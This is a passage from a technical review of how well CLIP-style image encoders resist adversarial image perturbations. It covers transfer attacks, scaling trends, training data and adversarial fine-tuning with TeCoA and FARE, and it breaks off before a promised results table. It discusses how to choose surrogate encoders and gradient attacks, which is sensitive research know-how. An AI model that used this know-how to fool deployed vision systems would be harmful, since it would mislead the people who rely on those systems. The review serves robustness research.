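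If large or unusual targets are hard to fool only because the pool lacks similar encoders, adding similar encoders should raise the success rate against them. The pool of 32 has no MetaCLIP encoder and no ViT of size H or above. The pool of 64 adds seven MetaCLIP encoders, an encoder closely related to the EVA-CLIP target, and a bigG trained with CLIPA. Yet average success on ImageNet rose by only 0.6 points, or about five points summed over the nine targets. Unless success fell on some of the other targets, it can't have risen by more than about five points on MetaCLIP's bigG.

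This is some evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a single pattern is a compromise between surrogates. Making it work on more large encoders could make it less effective against OpenAI's five encoders, since no surrogate pool includes a model trained on the same data as them. The average on STL10 rose by 6.7 points, so the result for one or two targets could have changed a lot.

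### Changing size or data separately

Comparing encoders of the same architecture removes some of this uncertainty. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) studies universal patches for infrared images, each computed on one encoder and then applied to four. These were two L/14s, one from OpenAI and one from MetaCLIP, an OpenCLIP B/16 and an EVA-CLIP G/14. Patches computed on OpenAI's L/14 had average success rates between 31% and 51%, compared with 13% to 28% for those computed on MetaCLIP's.

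The two L/14s differ mainly in their training data, so data alone can apparently halve how well an attack transfers. However, the comparison used the encoders as surrogates, so it doesn't directly measure how well they resist attack. It does make the unfamiliarity explanation more plausible for MetaCLIP encoders, since an encoder whose gradients differ from those of other encoders should be both a poor surrogate and a difficult target. The result may not carry over to typical web photographs, which are very different from infrared images. *XSPA* (2026), whose attack alters a sparse X-shaped set of pixels, also found that success varied across these four families and suggested pretraining as one reason, but its encoders differ in size and patch size as well as data.

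*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) tested CLIP's ViT-B/32, B/16 and L/14 as both sources and targets. Its attack keeps the predicted class the same but shifts the heat map that indicates which parts of the image match the text. Attack strength is measured by the overlap between the most important regions before and after the attack, with lower overlap meaning a stronger attack. Overlap was 0.44 to 0.47 when source and target were the same encoder, and 0.63 when the attack went from B/32 to L/14. Changes computed on B/32 transferred most broadly, while those computed on L/14 were more specific to it. An attacker with only a large surrogate may therefore do worse than one with a small surrogate, at least for heat maps. Because the attack leaves the predicted class unchanged, these results don't show whether L/14 would also keep more of its correct labels under transfer.

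The encoders trained on LAION-2B would allow a cleaner test because they differ in size but share a data source. An experimenter could attack all of them from surrogates trained on other data, measure each target's white-box distance on the same images, and estimate ρ from the two results. If the larger encoders resisted more of the transferred attacks only because ρ was smaller, their advantage would disappear once an attacker found a more similar surrogate.

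## Trends across many released models under non-optimised image changes

Optimised attacks on individual checkpoints have shown little benefit from scale, but Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report that robustness rises with both model size and training set size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, they tested 36 released vision models and fitted trend lines to the results. They did not optimise the image changes against any model, so the study measures something quite different from robust accuracy at 2/255. (The paper was presented at a NeurIPS workshop, and NeurIPS lists it as *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*.)

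### Thirty-six models and six kinds of change

The models have between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Sixteen are CLIP-style encoders: twelve CLIP models, from B/32 to H/14, and four SigLIP models. The others include supervised classifiers and self-supervised models such as Meta's DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions. Zimmerli and colleagues tested all of them on ImageNet classes with six kinds of change:

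- *Random perturbations* shift the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness of the whole image by a random amount.
- *Geometric masks, version 1* are semi-transparent circles laid over the image at four opacities, modelled on the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.
- *Geometric masks, version 2* are grids of nested polygons, in seven variants.
- *COCO objects* are objects cut out of ImageNet photographs and pasted, at the same size and position, onto a black or noisy background. After manual checks, 2,055 images remained.
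- *ImageNet-C* covers 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, at five severities.
- *ImageNet-R* contains 30,000 paintings, sketches and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and is one of the usual tests of natural distribution shift.

The attack success rate was measured for each change, then averaged within each kind of change and across the six kinds. The overall average ranges from 10.3% for the largest DINOv2 model to about 66% for ViT-MAE, a self-supervised model trained on ImageNet alone.

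The masks leave the objects recognisable to people. Six volunteers, choosing among ten easy classes, named 93% of images correctly under one of the hardest masks. CLIP's B/16 classified 69% correctly and an ordinary ResNet50 26%. After fine-tuning on images with a different polygon mask, the ResNet50 reached 87% without any increase in size. Its robustness carried over to new shapes but much less well to new colours.

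### The fitted lines

With D for the number of training images and P for the number of parameters, the two single-variable fits for the overall success rate, in per cent, are

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D, \qquad \text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} P$$

Each tenfold increase in data is associated with a success rate 3.16 points lower, and each tenfold increase in parameters with one 13.39 points lower. For a fivefold increase in data, from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, the predicted drop is 2.2 points (3.16 × log₁₀ 5). For a 21-fold increase in image encoder parameters, from 86 million in ViT-B to 1.8 billion in bigG, it is about 18 points (13.39 × log₁₀ 21).

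Larger models usually learn from more data, and the two quantities have a correlation of 0.59 in this set. Each single-variable line therefore picks up part of the other variable's effect. To separate them, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} P$$

They used principal component analysis to rotate the two variables onto uncorrelated axes, fitted a line there, and rotated back. This gives the same coefficients as an ordinary regression on both variables, so it is still difficult to tell the two correlated causes apart. The table shows the predicted drop in success rate under each fit.

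| Change in scale | Single-variable fit | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million to 2 billion pairs | 2.2 points | 0.3 points |
| ViT-B to bigG, image encoder only | 17.7 points | 16.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 to bigG, image and text networks | 16.5 points | 15.4 points |

The last row uses the fit more faithfully, because Zimmerli and colleagues counted the text network's parameters for CLIP models. Either way, the figure for bigG extends the trend beyond the largest CLIP model they tested, an H/14.

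### How firm the trends are

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but it publishes the results for every model. In an ordinary regression of those results on both model size and data, the 95% interval for the data slope runs from a drop of 3.7 points per tenfold increase to a rise of 2.8, so it is unclear whether more data helps or hurts once size is accounted for. The interval for the size slope runs from a drop of 3 points to a drop of 22. Size alone explains about 29% of the variance between models, and adding data raises that by less than one percentage point. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because these intervals treat the models as independent, but many are related (twelve are CLIP models and four are DINOv2 models).

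Most of the single-variable data trend comes from ImageNet-R. The success rate on that test falls by about 11 points per tenfold increase in data, compared with an average of only 1.5 points for the other five kinds of change, with an interval that includes zero. Zimmerli and colleagues plausibly suggest that large web collections probably already contain paintings and sketches. A model trained on many drawings of dogs will recognise another one, but this is little evidence about its resistance to an attacker.

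The data trend also depends on ViT-MAE. Zimmerli and colleagues froze this model and trained just a final classification layer, and it classified only 52% of unaltered images correctly. Without ViT-MAE, the single-variable data slope shrinks from 3.2 to 2.2 points and its interval also includes zero. The size slope hardly changes.

For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, they approximated the success rate by the relative fall in accuracy. This ignores images that a model classified wrongly before the change and correctly after it. In 684 cases where they could compute the true rate, the approximation was 3.1 points too low on average. Less accurate models have more wrong answers that could turn right, so the approximation probably makes them look slightly more robust than they are. The effect on the overall average should be about one point, which is small compared with the other problems.

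Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same data gives better evidence about the effect of size than the regression does. The last column of the table below gives the success rate of the geometric mask that worked best on each model.

| Models | Parameters | Average success rate | Most effective mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, S to G | 23M to 1,140M | 32.6% to 10.3% | 95.0% to 26.6% |
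| OpenAI CLIP, B/32 to L/14 | 151M to 428M | 42.8% to 26.5% | 95.5% to 78.2% |
| CLIP on DFN-2B, B/16 to L/14 | 150M to 428M | 30.3% to 24.0% | 86.6% to 87.7% |
| EVA-CLIP, B/16 to L/14 | 150M to 428M | 29.7% to 18.5% | 88.4% to 69.8% |
| SigLIP, B/16 to SO400/14 | 203M to 878M | 30.5% to 18.8% | 83.1% to 71.7% |

The average improves with model size in all five families, so the benefit under these changes looks real. The amount of benefit is harder to estimate because the larger CLIP-style encoders also have smaller patches, and the larger SigLIP model takes larger images. Patch size alone can make a large difference. Two supervised ViT-L models in the study have the same training data and the same number of parameters, so a regression on parameter counts treats them as identical. Yet the average success rate is 31.8% for the model with 16-pixel patches and 39.7% for the model with 32-pixel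 patches.

### CLIP models and the data line

In the results published by Zimmerli and colleagues, five of the twelve CLIP models have a higher success rate than the data line predicts, meaning they do worse, and seven have a lower one. This doesn't quite support their statement that most CLIP models do worse than their data volume predicts, which they attribute to the quality of web-collected captions. All seven models that do better are size L or H, and all five that do worse are base-size. Of those five, the three B/32 models are about 14 points above the line and the two B/16 models are about 4 points above it. The SigLIP models split by size in the same way.

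Small encoders with large patches therefore account for the shortfall, and there is no need to assume that web data is harmful. Data quality may still matter, and the study's comparison of individual CLIP checkpoints of the same size is a better way to check.

The study also fits separate lines for web-crawled data and other data. The web line is nearly 7 points higher for the same number of images, but this gap is not good evidence of a penalty for web data. The published line for other data matches the results only if it includes the four SigLIP models, and Google collected their training data, WebLI, from the web too. The comparison is therefore between CLIP models plus one larger vision-language model and all the other models.

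### Average changes and worst-case changes

The paper calls its tests black-box attacks. The term usually describes an attacker who can't see the model's weights but still searches for a harmful change, by querying the model or using a surrogate. These tests involve no search, since every model gets the same masks and kinds of blur, and the hue shift is random. The success rate therefore measures how often a model fails on a typical change from a fixed list, whereas robust accuracy measures how often it withstands the worst change within the perturbation budget.

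The non-optimised changes also have no size limit. A mask at opacity 140 can move a colour value by up to 140 steps on the 0–255 scale, while an optimised change with a budget of 2/255 can move it by at most 2. The optimised change still does far more damage, because its effects on the margin add up instead of mostly cancelling out.

OpenAI's L/14 withstands the changes in this study on about 73% of the images it initially gets right, and the B/32 on about 57%. The same checkpoints both scored about zero under the white-box attacks at 2/255 described earlier.

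Scaling up an encoder can make it more robust to typical image changes without making it more robust to worst-case ones. Suppose that one in a thousand of the changes allowed at 2/255 fools a small encoder, and one in a million fools a large one. Randomly chosen changes will fool the large encoder a thousand times less often, but an attacker who follows the gradient will find a change that fools each encoder, so robust accuracy will be zero for both.

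Even a very small search, such as picking the most effective of the eleven masks for each model, can remove the gain. In the table above, the average success rate for the two encoders trained on DFN-2B falls by 6 points from B/16 to L/14, but the most effective mask works slightly better on the larger encoder. The other four families keep a gain under their most effective mask. Picking one mask per model is a much weaker search than computing a new change for every image.

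In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured how much of their clean accuracy 326 released image classifiers kept under two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, and on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The two scores had no statistically significant rank correlation, so a model's ranking on corrupted images is a poor guide to its ranking under gradient attacks. Models with more parameters tended to keep more of their accuracy under attack.

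In one of their comparisons, models trained on more data were more robust to image corruption but less robust to attack. They matched 16 transformers trained on ImageNet with versions trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The share of accuracy kept on corrupted images rose from 69% to 75%, while the share kept under attack fell from 21% to 17%. They also compared 24 vision-language models with supervised models using the same backbones. On drawings, silhouettes and other shifted images, the vision-language models on average kept all of their accuracy, while the supervised models kept 56%. Under attack, the vision-language models kept 10% and the supervised models kept 18%.

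The two drops under attack are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The attacks were also fairly mild, since OpenAI's L/14 kept 32% of its accuracy under them. Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions, which makes the lack of correlation more convincing.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models, none of them CLIP-style encoders, using only optimised attacks. It found that architecture mattered more than size, though greater depth within one architecture slightly increased the ℓ∞ change needed to fool the model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws for robustness to optimised changes, but for small-image classifiers trained on attacked images. The equivalent for standard CLIP-style encoders would be to run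 gradient attacks on the 36 models and fit the same lines, which Zimmerli and colleagues leave to future work. At 2/255 the attacks would probably succeed nearly 100% of the time on all the models, making the lines flat, so the budget would have to be well below 1/255 for a slope to show.

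## Encoders of one size trained on different data or with a different recipe

Zimmerli and colleagues tested six L/14 encoders with about 428 million parameters each, and their image changes fooled the encoders at average rates ranging from 18.5% to 27.1%. The training data and recipe must account for most of that difference. There is little evidence on whether they also affect resistance to optimised attacks.

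### How the recipes differ

An image's distance from misclassification is roughly its margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient. A training recipe could increase that distance by moving the classes further apart or by making the scores less sensitive to changes in pixels. None of the recipes below was designed to do either, though each could have some effect.

Most of these training sets are made by discarding data from a larger collection. LAION ran an OpenAI CLIP model over image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and dropped pairs whose image and caption had a similarity below about 0.3. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) notes that LAION-5B, which contains LAION-2B, was filtered from about 50 billion images. The DataComp team used a stricter filter and kept 1.4 billion of 12.8 billion pairs, requiring both a high similarity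 and an image that resembled ImageNet's training photographs. For DFN, Apple trained a separate network to score pairs and kept the best-scoring ones.

Captions that match their images better add less noise to the training data. In Bubeck and Sellke's formula, the model then has less to memorise, and in the Gaussian data model, the weights contain less noise. Both effects would make gradients smaller. However, filtering strictly for well-matched captions may also remove cluttered photographs and partly hidden objects, which could leave the encoder with narrow margins on such images.

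MetaCLIP balances its training data instead of scoring it. Meta's researchers matched captions against a list of about 500,000 words and phrases, and in the 400-million-pair version they kept at most 20,000 pairs for each entry. This removes most of the pairs for common subjects but none for rare ones. It should widen margins for rare classes, though it may narrow them somewhat for common ones.

SigLIP changes the loss. The original contrastive loss makes all the captions in a batch compete for each image. SigLIP's sigmoid loss asks of every image-caption combination separately whether the two belong together. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and caption j, as before, and $z_{ij}$ equal to +1 for true pairs and −1 for all others,

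$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(s_{ij}/\tau + b)}}$$

The model learns the bias b and the temperature τ, which together set a threshold at $s = -b\tau$. The loss is low when true pairs score well above this threshold and false pairs score well below it.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and b is −15, so that the threshold is 0.15. A true pair with similarity 0.20 and a false pair with similarity 0.10 add almost nothing to the loss. If both similarities rise by 0.20, the false pair, now at 0.30, adds about 15 to its image's loss. The original loss would not change, since it depends only on differences between similarities. Zero-shot classification also depends only on these differences, so the threshold itself does not increase the margin.

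The two losses require different margins during training. With the softmax loss, a batch of 32,768 and a temperature τ of 0.01, the right caption needs a similarity lead of about 0.10 over 32,767 equally similar wrong ones to get half the probability. The required lead grows with batch size. With the sigmoid loss, the probability for a given pair does not depend on batch size. However, neither loss penalises steep gradients, so a wider margin may come with a larger gradient.

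EVA-CLIP trains its image encoder on pictures with some patches masked before contrastive training on captions. In this first stage, the encoder learns to predict the vectors that a CLIP-style model with about a billion parameters produces for the missing patches. The EVA02 versions also use different transformer blocks, with gated layers that multiply two learned signals together, extra normalisation, and a different way of encoding each patch's position. Multiplying signals could make gradients steeper, and the extra normalisation could make them steeper or shallower.

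### White-box comparisons at one size

Testing these ideas would require running the same strong white-box attack on several undefended encoders that share an architecture but were trained on different data or with one change to the recipe. None of the studies discussed here does quite this.

*CLIPure* (2025) covers the widest range of recipes. On ImageNet, its undefended CLIP model had 74.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack's two APGD attacks at 4/255. *CLIPure* also tests EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and CoCa (which also learns to write captions), but reports their results only with the defence switched on. That defence moves the image's vector towards the vector for the unfinished phrase "a photo of a" before classification.

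With the defence, robust accuracy was 72.6% and clean accuracy 76.3%, a suspiciously small gap. The researchers explain that the attack in their main experiments did not take its gradients through the whole adjustment, which resulted in what they call gradient obfuscation. When an attack seldom succeeds, robust accuracy stays close to clean accuracy, so ranking encoders by either measure gives similar results. CLIPA encoders had higher robust accuracy than others of similar size, with the H/14 reaching 79.3%, but they also had higher clean accuracy. We therefore can't tell from this ranking whether CLIPA's recipe makes an encoder harder to fool.

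*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares CLIP with SigLIP as the image encoder of a chatbot, with the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The paper concludes that CLIP does better at 4/255 and SigLIP at 8/255 and 16/255. Its scores for captioning and for questions about photographs are as follows.

| Encoder | Budget and attack | Captions (COCO) | Questions (VQAv2) |
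|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4/255, APGD | 87.1 | 50.2 |
| SigLIP | 4/255, APGD | 2.5 | 23.3 |
| CLIP | 16/255, PGD | 10.3 | 29.6 |
| SigLIP | 16/255, PGD | 11.8 | 31.0 |

CLIP's very large lead at 4/255 probably comes from a failed attack. In the LLaVA experiments described earlier, a chatbot with an OpenAI CLIP encoder fell to 0.3% on questions about photographs at the same budget. The attack results on the CLIP system are also inconsistent. On questions about text in images, ordinary PGD left a score of 6.7, while APGD, which should be stronger, left 19.0. At 16/255, where both systems do badly, they differ by less than two points on either task. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because SigLIP and CLIP have different training data too.

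*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) hints that the sigmoid loss gives no large protection. The paper uses its own score, ITE, rather than robust accuracy. SigLIP scored between 0.08 and 0.35 across all attack budgets, about the same as undefended CLIP, while encoders hardened by four different methods scored between 3.3 and 5.0 at the largest budget. The paper cautions that SigLIP differs from the CLIP encoders in loss, size and recipe at once. The effects of these differences could in principle cancel out, but if the sigmoid loss protected as well as deliberate hardening, the scores would probably have shown it.

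*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests encoders on judging how similar images look, and its results show no visible difference between architectures. Three undefended base-size encoders trained on LAION-2B (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the convolutional ConvNeXt-B) scored between 85% and 87% on clean images and 0.1% or less under attack. Scores this close to zero could hide a sizeable difference in robustness.

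The closest match on data comes from Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, who attacked OpenAI and LAION encoders of the same sizes. Their main attack needs no class names. It changes the image so that its vector becomes as dissimilar as possible from the original one:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big), \qquad \max_k|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon$$

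Here f is the image encoder without its final layer, which maps into the space shared with text. Inkawhich and colleagues wanted to fool a detector that rejects images belonging to none of the expected classes. Success therefore depends on both how far the image's vector moves and how the detector's scores are distributed. Two encoders could be equally easy to disturb and still get different results because one gives ordinary images higher scores. This measure would not rank encoders by distance to the nearest class boundary.

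The white-box evidence thus leaves the effect of the recipe unknown. As with size, settling the question would take tests at tiny budgets.

### Results on corrupted images

Comparisons at a fixed size are much easier to find for image changes that were not optimised to fool a model. The table gives results from Zimmerli and colleagues for 13 encoders. The columns after clean accuracy show how often the image changes succeed, so lower is better. They cover corruptions (ImageNet-C), paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), the most opaque circle mask, and the average of all six kinds of change.

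| Encoder | Training data | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Circle mask | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP, 400M pairs | 72.3% | 28.9% | 9.5% | 83.0% | 27.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP, 2.5B pairs | 74.2% | 24.9% | 8.3% | 77.3% | 24.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400M pairs | 70.8% | 24.8% | 11.0% | 78.2% | 26.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 78.9% | 22.0% | 9.0% | 87.7% | 24.0% |
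| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.4B pairs | 76.9% | 21.7% | 7.8% | 80.9% | 23.1% |
| EVA02-L/14 | LAION and COYO, 2B pairs | 77.4% | 15.4% | 6.3% | 69.8% | 18.5% |
| SigLIP B/16 | WebLI | 73.2% | 37.5% | 8.0% | 81.8% | 30.5% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | WebLI | 69.2% | 32.5% | 8.8% | 85.4% | 29.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 74.0% | 33.3% | 15.3% | 86.6% | 30.3% |
| EVA02-B/16 | LAION and COYO, 2B pairs | 72.6% | 26.5% | 17.0% | 88.4% | 29.7% |
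| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400M pairs | 59.6% | 35.6% | 26.7% | 95.3% | 42.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 59.4% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 94.1% | 41.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 63.7% | 37.5% | 19.5% | 95.1% | 40.2% |

Recipes seem to affect which changes fool an encoder more than how often it is fooled overall. The four B/16 encoders differ by up to 11 points on ImageNet-C, but their averages lie within one point of each other. EVA02-B does best on corruptions and worst on paintings and the circle mask, while SigLIP does the reverse. Testing only on corruptions would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing only on paintings about which of these two recipes is better at this size.

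Training on DFN's data shows a similar trade-off. The DFN L/14 resists changes of colour and brightness well but does worse under the most opaque circles than any other L/14. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed photographs of partly hidden objects. The other DFN encoders fit this idea, since the same mask has a success rate of about 87% at sizes B, L and H, while for EVA02 the rate falls from 88% to 70% between B and L. Nobody has tested the explanation directly by counting partly hidden objects in the filtered data or by training without the filter.

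### Curation against volume

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful curation matters more than the amount of data. Part of their evidence is Meta's DINOv2, which does better than the CLIP models after training on only 142 million curated images. But DINOv2 learns without captions, and its classifier was trained on ImageNet's own labels, which probably widens its margins. Its results are therefore weak evidence that curation would do the same for a CLIP-style encoder.

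Pairs of encoders with the same architecture allow a better test.

| Comparison | What mainly changes | ImageNet-C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, OpenAI to LAION-400M | source | 35.6% to 38.4% | 42.8% to 41.9% |
| L/14, OpenAI to MetaCLIP 400M | source | 24.8% to 28.9% | 26.5% to 27.1% |
| B/32, LAION-400M to LAION-2B | volume, about fivefold | 38.4% to 37.5% | 41.9% to 40.2% |
| L/14, MetaCLIP 400M to 2.5B | volume, about sixfold | 28.9% to 24.9% | 27.1% to 24.3% |
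| L/14, MetaCLIP 2.5B to DataComp-1B | selection, with fewer pairs | 24.9% to 21.7% | 24.3% to 23.1% |

On corruptions, changing the data source at about 400 million pairs makes a difference of 3 to 4 points, at least as much as using five or six times as much data, which supports the conclusion about curation. Averaged over all six kinds of change, though, the source makes a difference of less than one point, while more data lowers the success rate by 1.7 and 2.8 points. These drops are close to what the study's single-variable data line predicts and several times larger than the joint fit predicts. MetaCLIP's data is curated, and the larger version helps on all six kinds of change, although Zimmerli and colleagues cite it as an example of scale without quality control bringing minimal benefits.

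DataComp-1B is better evidence that data selection helps. The L/14 trained on it beats MetaCLIP's on both measures with just over half as many pairs. Some of this advantage may come from the test, since DataComp's filter favoured images that resemble ImageNet's and all six kinds of change start from ImageNet classes. An encoder trained on similar images should have wider margins on the test images. The same filter might help less on satellite images or X-rays.

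Comparing the two LAION encoders is the closest thing to a test of the amount of training data alone, because LAION collected both datasets in much the same way. The encoder trained on more data scores only 0.9 points higher on ImageNet-C. Random sampling of the test images would explain at most a few tenths of a point, but a second training run with a different random seed could well produce a different gap.

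The measurement also slightly understates the gain, because the approximation that Zimmerli and colleagues used for ImageNet-C favors less accurate models. If clean accuracy is A and a share w of the initially misclassified images become correctly classified, the measured success rate is too low by w(1 − A)/A. With w at 5%, the error is 3.4 points for the LAION-400M encoder and 2.8 for the LAION-2B encoder, so the real gain would be about 1.5 points.

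Even the LAION-400M and LAION-2B encoders probably differ in more than data volume. In Cherti and colleagues' experiments, LAION-2B gave higher clean accuracy than LAION-400M only with the longest training. In the results above, the LAION-2B encoder leads by more than 4 points on clean images, so it almost certainly trained for longer. Longer training could account for some or all of the gain attributed to volume in the table. The LAION-2B encoder also uses a slightly different activation function, as does MetaCLIP's larger model.

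SigLIP's results are another reason to doubt that more data alone helps much. It was trained on far more data than the DFN and EVA02 encoders of the same size, yet it does worse than both on corruptions. (The study lists 22 billion images for WebLI, SigLIP's training dataset, probably by adding its 10 billion images to its 12 billion texts.) SigLIP 2 was trained on the same data source with additional losses, and ImageNet-C corruptions have a 5-point lower success rate against it than against SigLIP. However, SigLIP 2 also classified fewer clean images correctly in these tests, so some of the hard images that count against SigLIP may not count against SigLIP 2.

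### What explains EVA-CLIP's lead

EVA02-L has the lowest average of the L/14 encoders by almost 5 points. Zimmerli and colleagues say it has the same architecture as the MetaCLIP and DFN encoders, and attribute its result to its training data, which combines 1.6 billion pairs from LAION-2B with 400 million from COYO. But its transformer blocks are altered, so the architecture is different. It also started with weights from masked-image training, through which it had learned indirectly from a larger CLIP-style model. Some of its lead could therefore come from that model's scale.

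EVA02-L/14's lead can't be explained by more caption training, because the public checkpoint saw 4 billion samples, judging by its name, while OpenAI's L/14 saw 12.8 billion. Separating the remaining causes would require training an ordinary ViT-L/14 on EVA's data and an EVA02-L from random weights.

Earlier controlled experiments also give little support to the idea that combining sources caused the improvement. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources: Flickr photographs, LAION, Conceptual Captions, Reddit, Shutterstock and Wikipedia. Most training sets had no more than 15 million pairs. They tested the models on four natural distribution shifts and compared accuracy on each shifted set with accuracy on ImageNet, so that a model didn't count as robust just because it was more accurate overall.

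No data source was best on every test. Shutterstock did best on sketches and Reddit on objects in unusual positions, while Wikipedia's more careful curation gave no consistent advantage. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed Flickr and LAION pairs, robustness was between the levels for the two sources and shifted smoothly with the proportions. Using all 30 million pairs instead of 15 million raised accuracy without changing this pattern. Adding a weaker source therefore diluted the benefit of the better one. EVA's data is more than a hundred times larger, so the result may not apply to it, but crediting EVA's robustness to its data mixture now requires evidence.

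Nguyen and colleagues built on *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), which compared training on Flickr data and on captioned ImageNet photographs. That paper attributes CLIP's robustness to natural shifts mainly to the choice of training images, rather than to dataset size, language supervision or the contrastive loss. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly excluded adversarial examples from their tests. Their small models would still suit a white-box study, since the image encoder stays the same while the data source changes.

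## What changes when encoders are trained on attacked images

An encoder could fail under attack because a network of its size can't be both accurate and robust, or because nothing in its training rewarded robustness. Adversarial training helps separate these explanations because it changes the training images but not the architecture. Adversarially trained encoders also allow a better test of scale than undefended ones, because they classify enough attacked images correctly at standard perturbation budgets for us to measure differences between them.

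### The min-max objective and two fine-tuning losses

Ordinary training minimises the loss on images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell_\theta(x_i + \delta_i)$$

A few PGD steps approximate the inner maximum, and the optimiser then updates the weights θ on the resulting images. For small ε, training on these images adds roughly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient to the clean loss, so the objective penalises large gradients.

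Starting from a finished encoder is much cheaper than starting from random weights. TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes the image encoder to classify attacked ImageNet photographs correctly. The text vectors $w_c$ stay fixed:

$$\ell_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,w_y \cdot u_\theta(x+\delta)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\,w_c \cdot u_\theta(x+\delta)/\tau}}$$

FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no labels. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean image. With $g_\theta$ for the image vector before rescaling to length one, and $g_0$ for the frozen original encoder,

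$$\ell_{\text{FARE}} = \lVert g_\theta(x+\delta) - g_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

If the two image vectors, scaled to unit length, are a distance d apart, the gap in score between classes y and b can shrink by at most $d\,\lVert w_y - w_b\rVert$. The original prediction does not change as long as d is less than the original margin divided by $\lVert w_y - w_b\rVert$. For example, with a margin of 0.05 and two class texts whose similarity is 0.8, d must stay below about 0.08, which means the image vectors must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.997. This bound holds for any set of class names, so FARE's protection can carry over to classes outside ImageNet.

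FARE can only preserve the original encoder's margins, while TeCoA can widen them for the classes it trains on. *Double Visual Defense* reports that TeCoA at 2/255 raised an L/14's clean ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 80.1% but lowered its average clean accuracy on nine other datasets from 72.7% to 54.8%. FARE at the same budget gave 74.5% on ImageNet and an average of 64.1% on the other datasets.

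### Capacity or objective

In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, fine-tuning OpenAI's L/14 with FARE at 2/255 raised its accuracy under attacks at that budget from zero to 47.6%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 74.7%. The fine-tuning took 20,000 steps of 128 images, or about two passes through ImageNet. An L/14 can therefore be far more robust than ordinary pretraining makes it.

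In tests by Wang and colleagues, about 64% of the images this encoder classifies correctly are still classified correctly under attack at 2/255, and about 23% at 4/255. A log-normal curve through both points has a median distance of about 2.5/255 and a spread of 0.64, close to the 0.6 assumed earlier. The median for the undefended L/14 was probably below 0.4/255, so a brief fine-tuning run increased the median distance at least sixfold.

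Capacity may still matter at larger perturbation budgets. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a B/32 encoder with five methods and tested each version at the budget used to train it. With their best method, average clean accuracy over 15 datasets fell from 64.9% before fine-tuning to 62.1% after training at 1/255 and 38.8% after training at 4/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.7% at 1/255 and 14.7% at 4/255. A larger encoder might lose less accuracy, but so might a small one trained on more than ImageNet.

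### Larger encoders under the same fine-tuning

Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended FARE to H/14 and g/14. The last column below gives the share of initially correct images that survive.

| Encoder | Fine-tuning steps | Images per step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | 20,000 | 128 | 74.7% | 47.6% | 64% |
| H/14 | 10,000 | 128 | 76.8% | 48.4% | 63% |
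| g/14 | 10,000 | 64 | 73.8% | 41.8% | 57% |

The H/14 leads by 0.8 points only because it gets more clean images right. Among images that each encoder classifies correctly, the L/14 does slightly better. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the smaller batch may explain the fall at g/14. But halving the batch at the same number of steps also halves the number of attacked images used in training. Because FARE's loss treats each image separately, the smaller number of images seems at least as likely a cause as the batch size.

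The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger encoders had less fine-tuning and different pretraining data. The H/14 matched the L/14 after half as many images, which could be a benefit of size, but could equally mean that the second pass through ImageNet adds little.

In 2026, Dong and colleagues compared B/32 with ViT-L under five methods, all at 1/255. PMG-FT adds a penalty for drifting from the original encoder's outputs. AoS, a 2025 method, uses many more image and text variations. Dong and colleagues' own method also attacks broader categories, such as "canine" as well as "wolf". The figures are averages over 15 datasets, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

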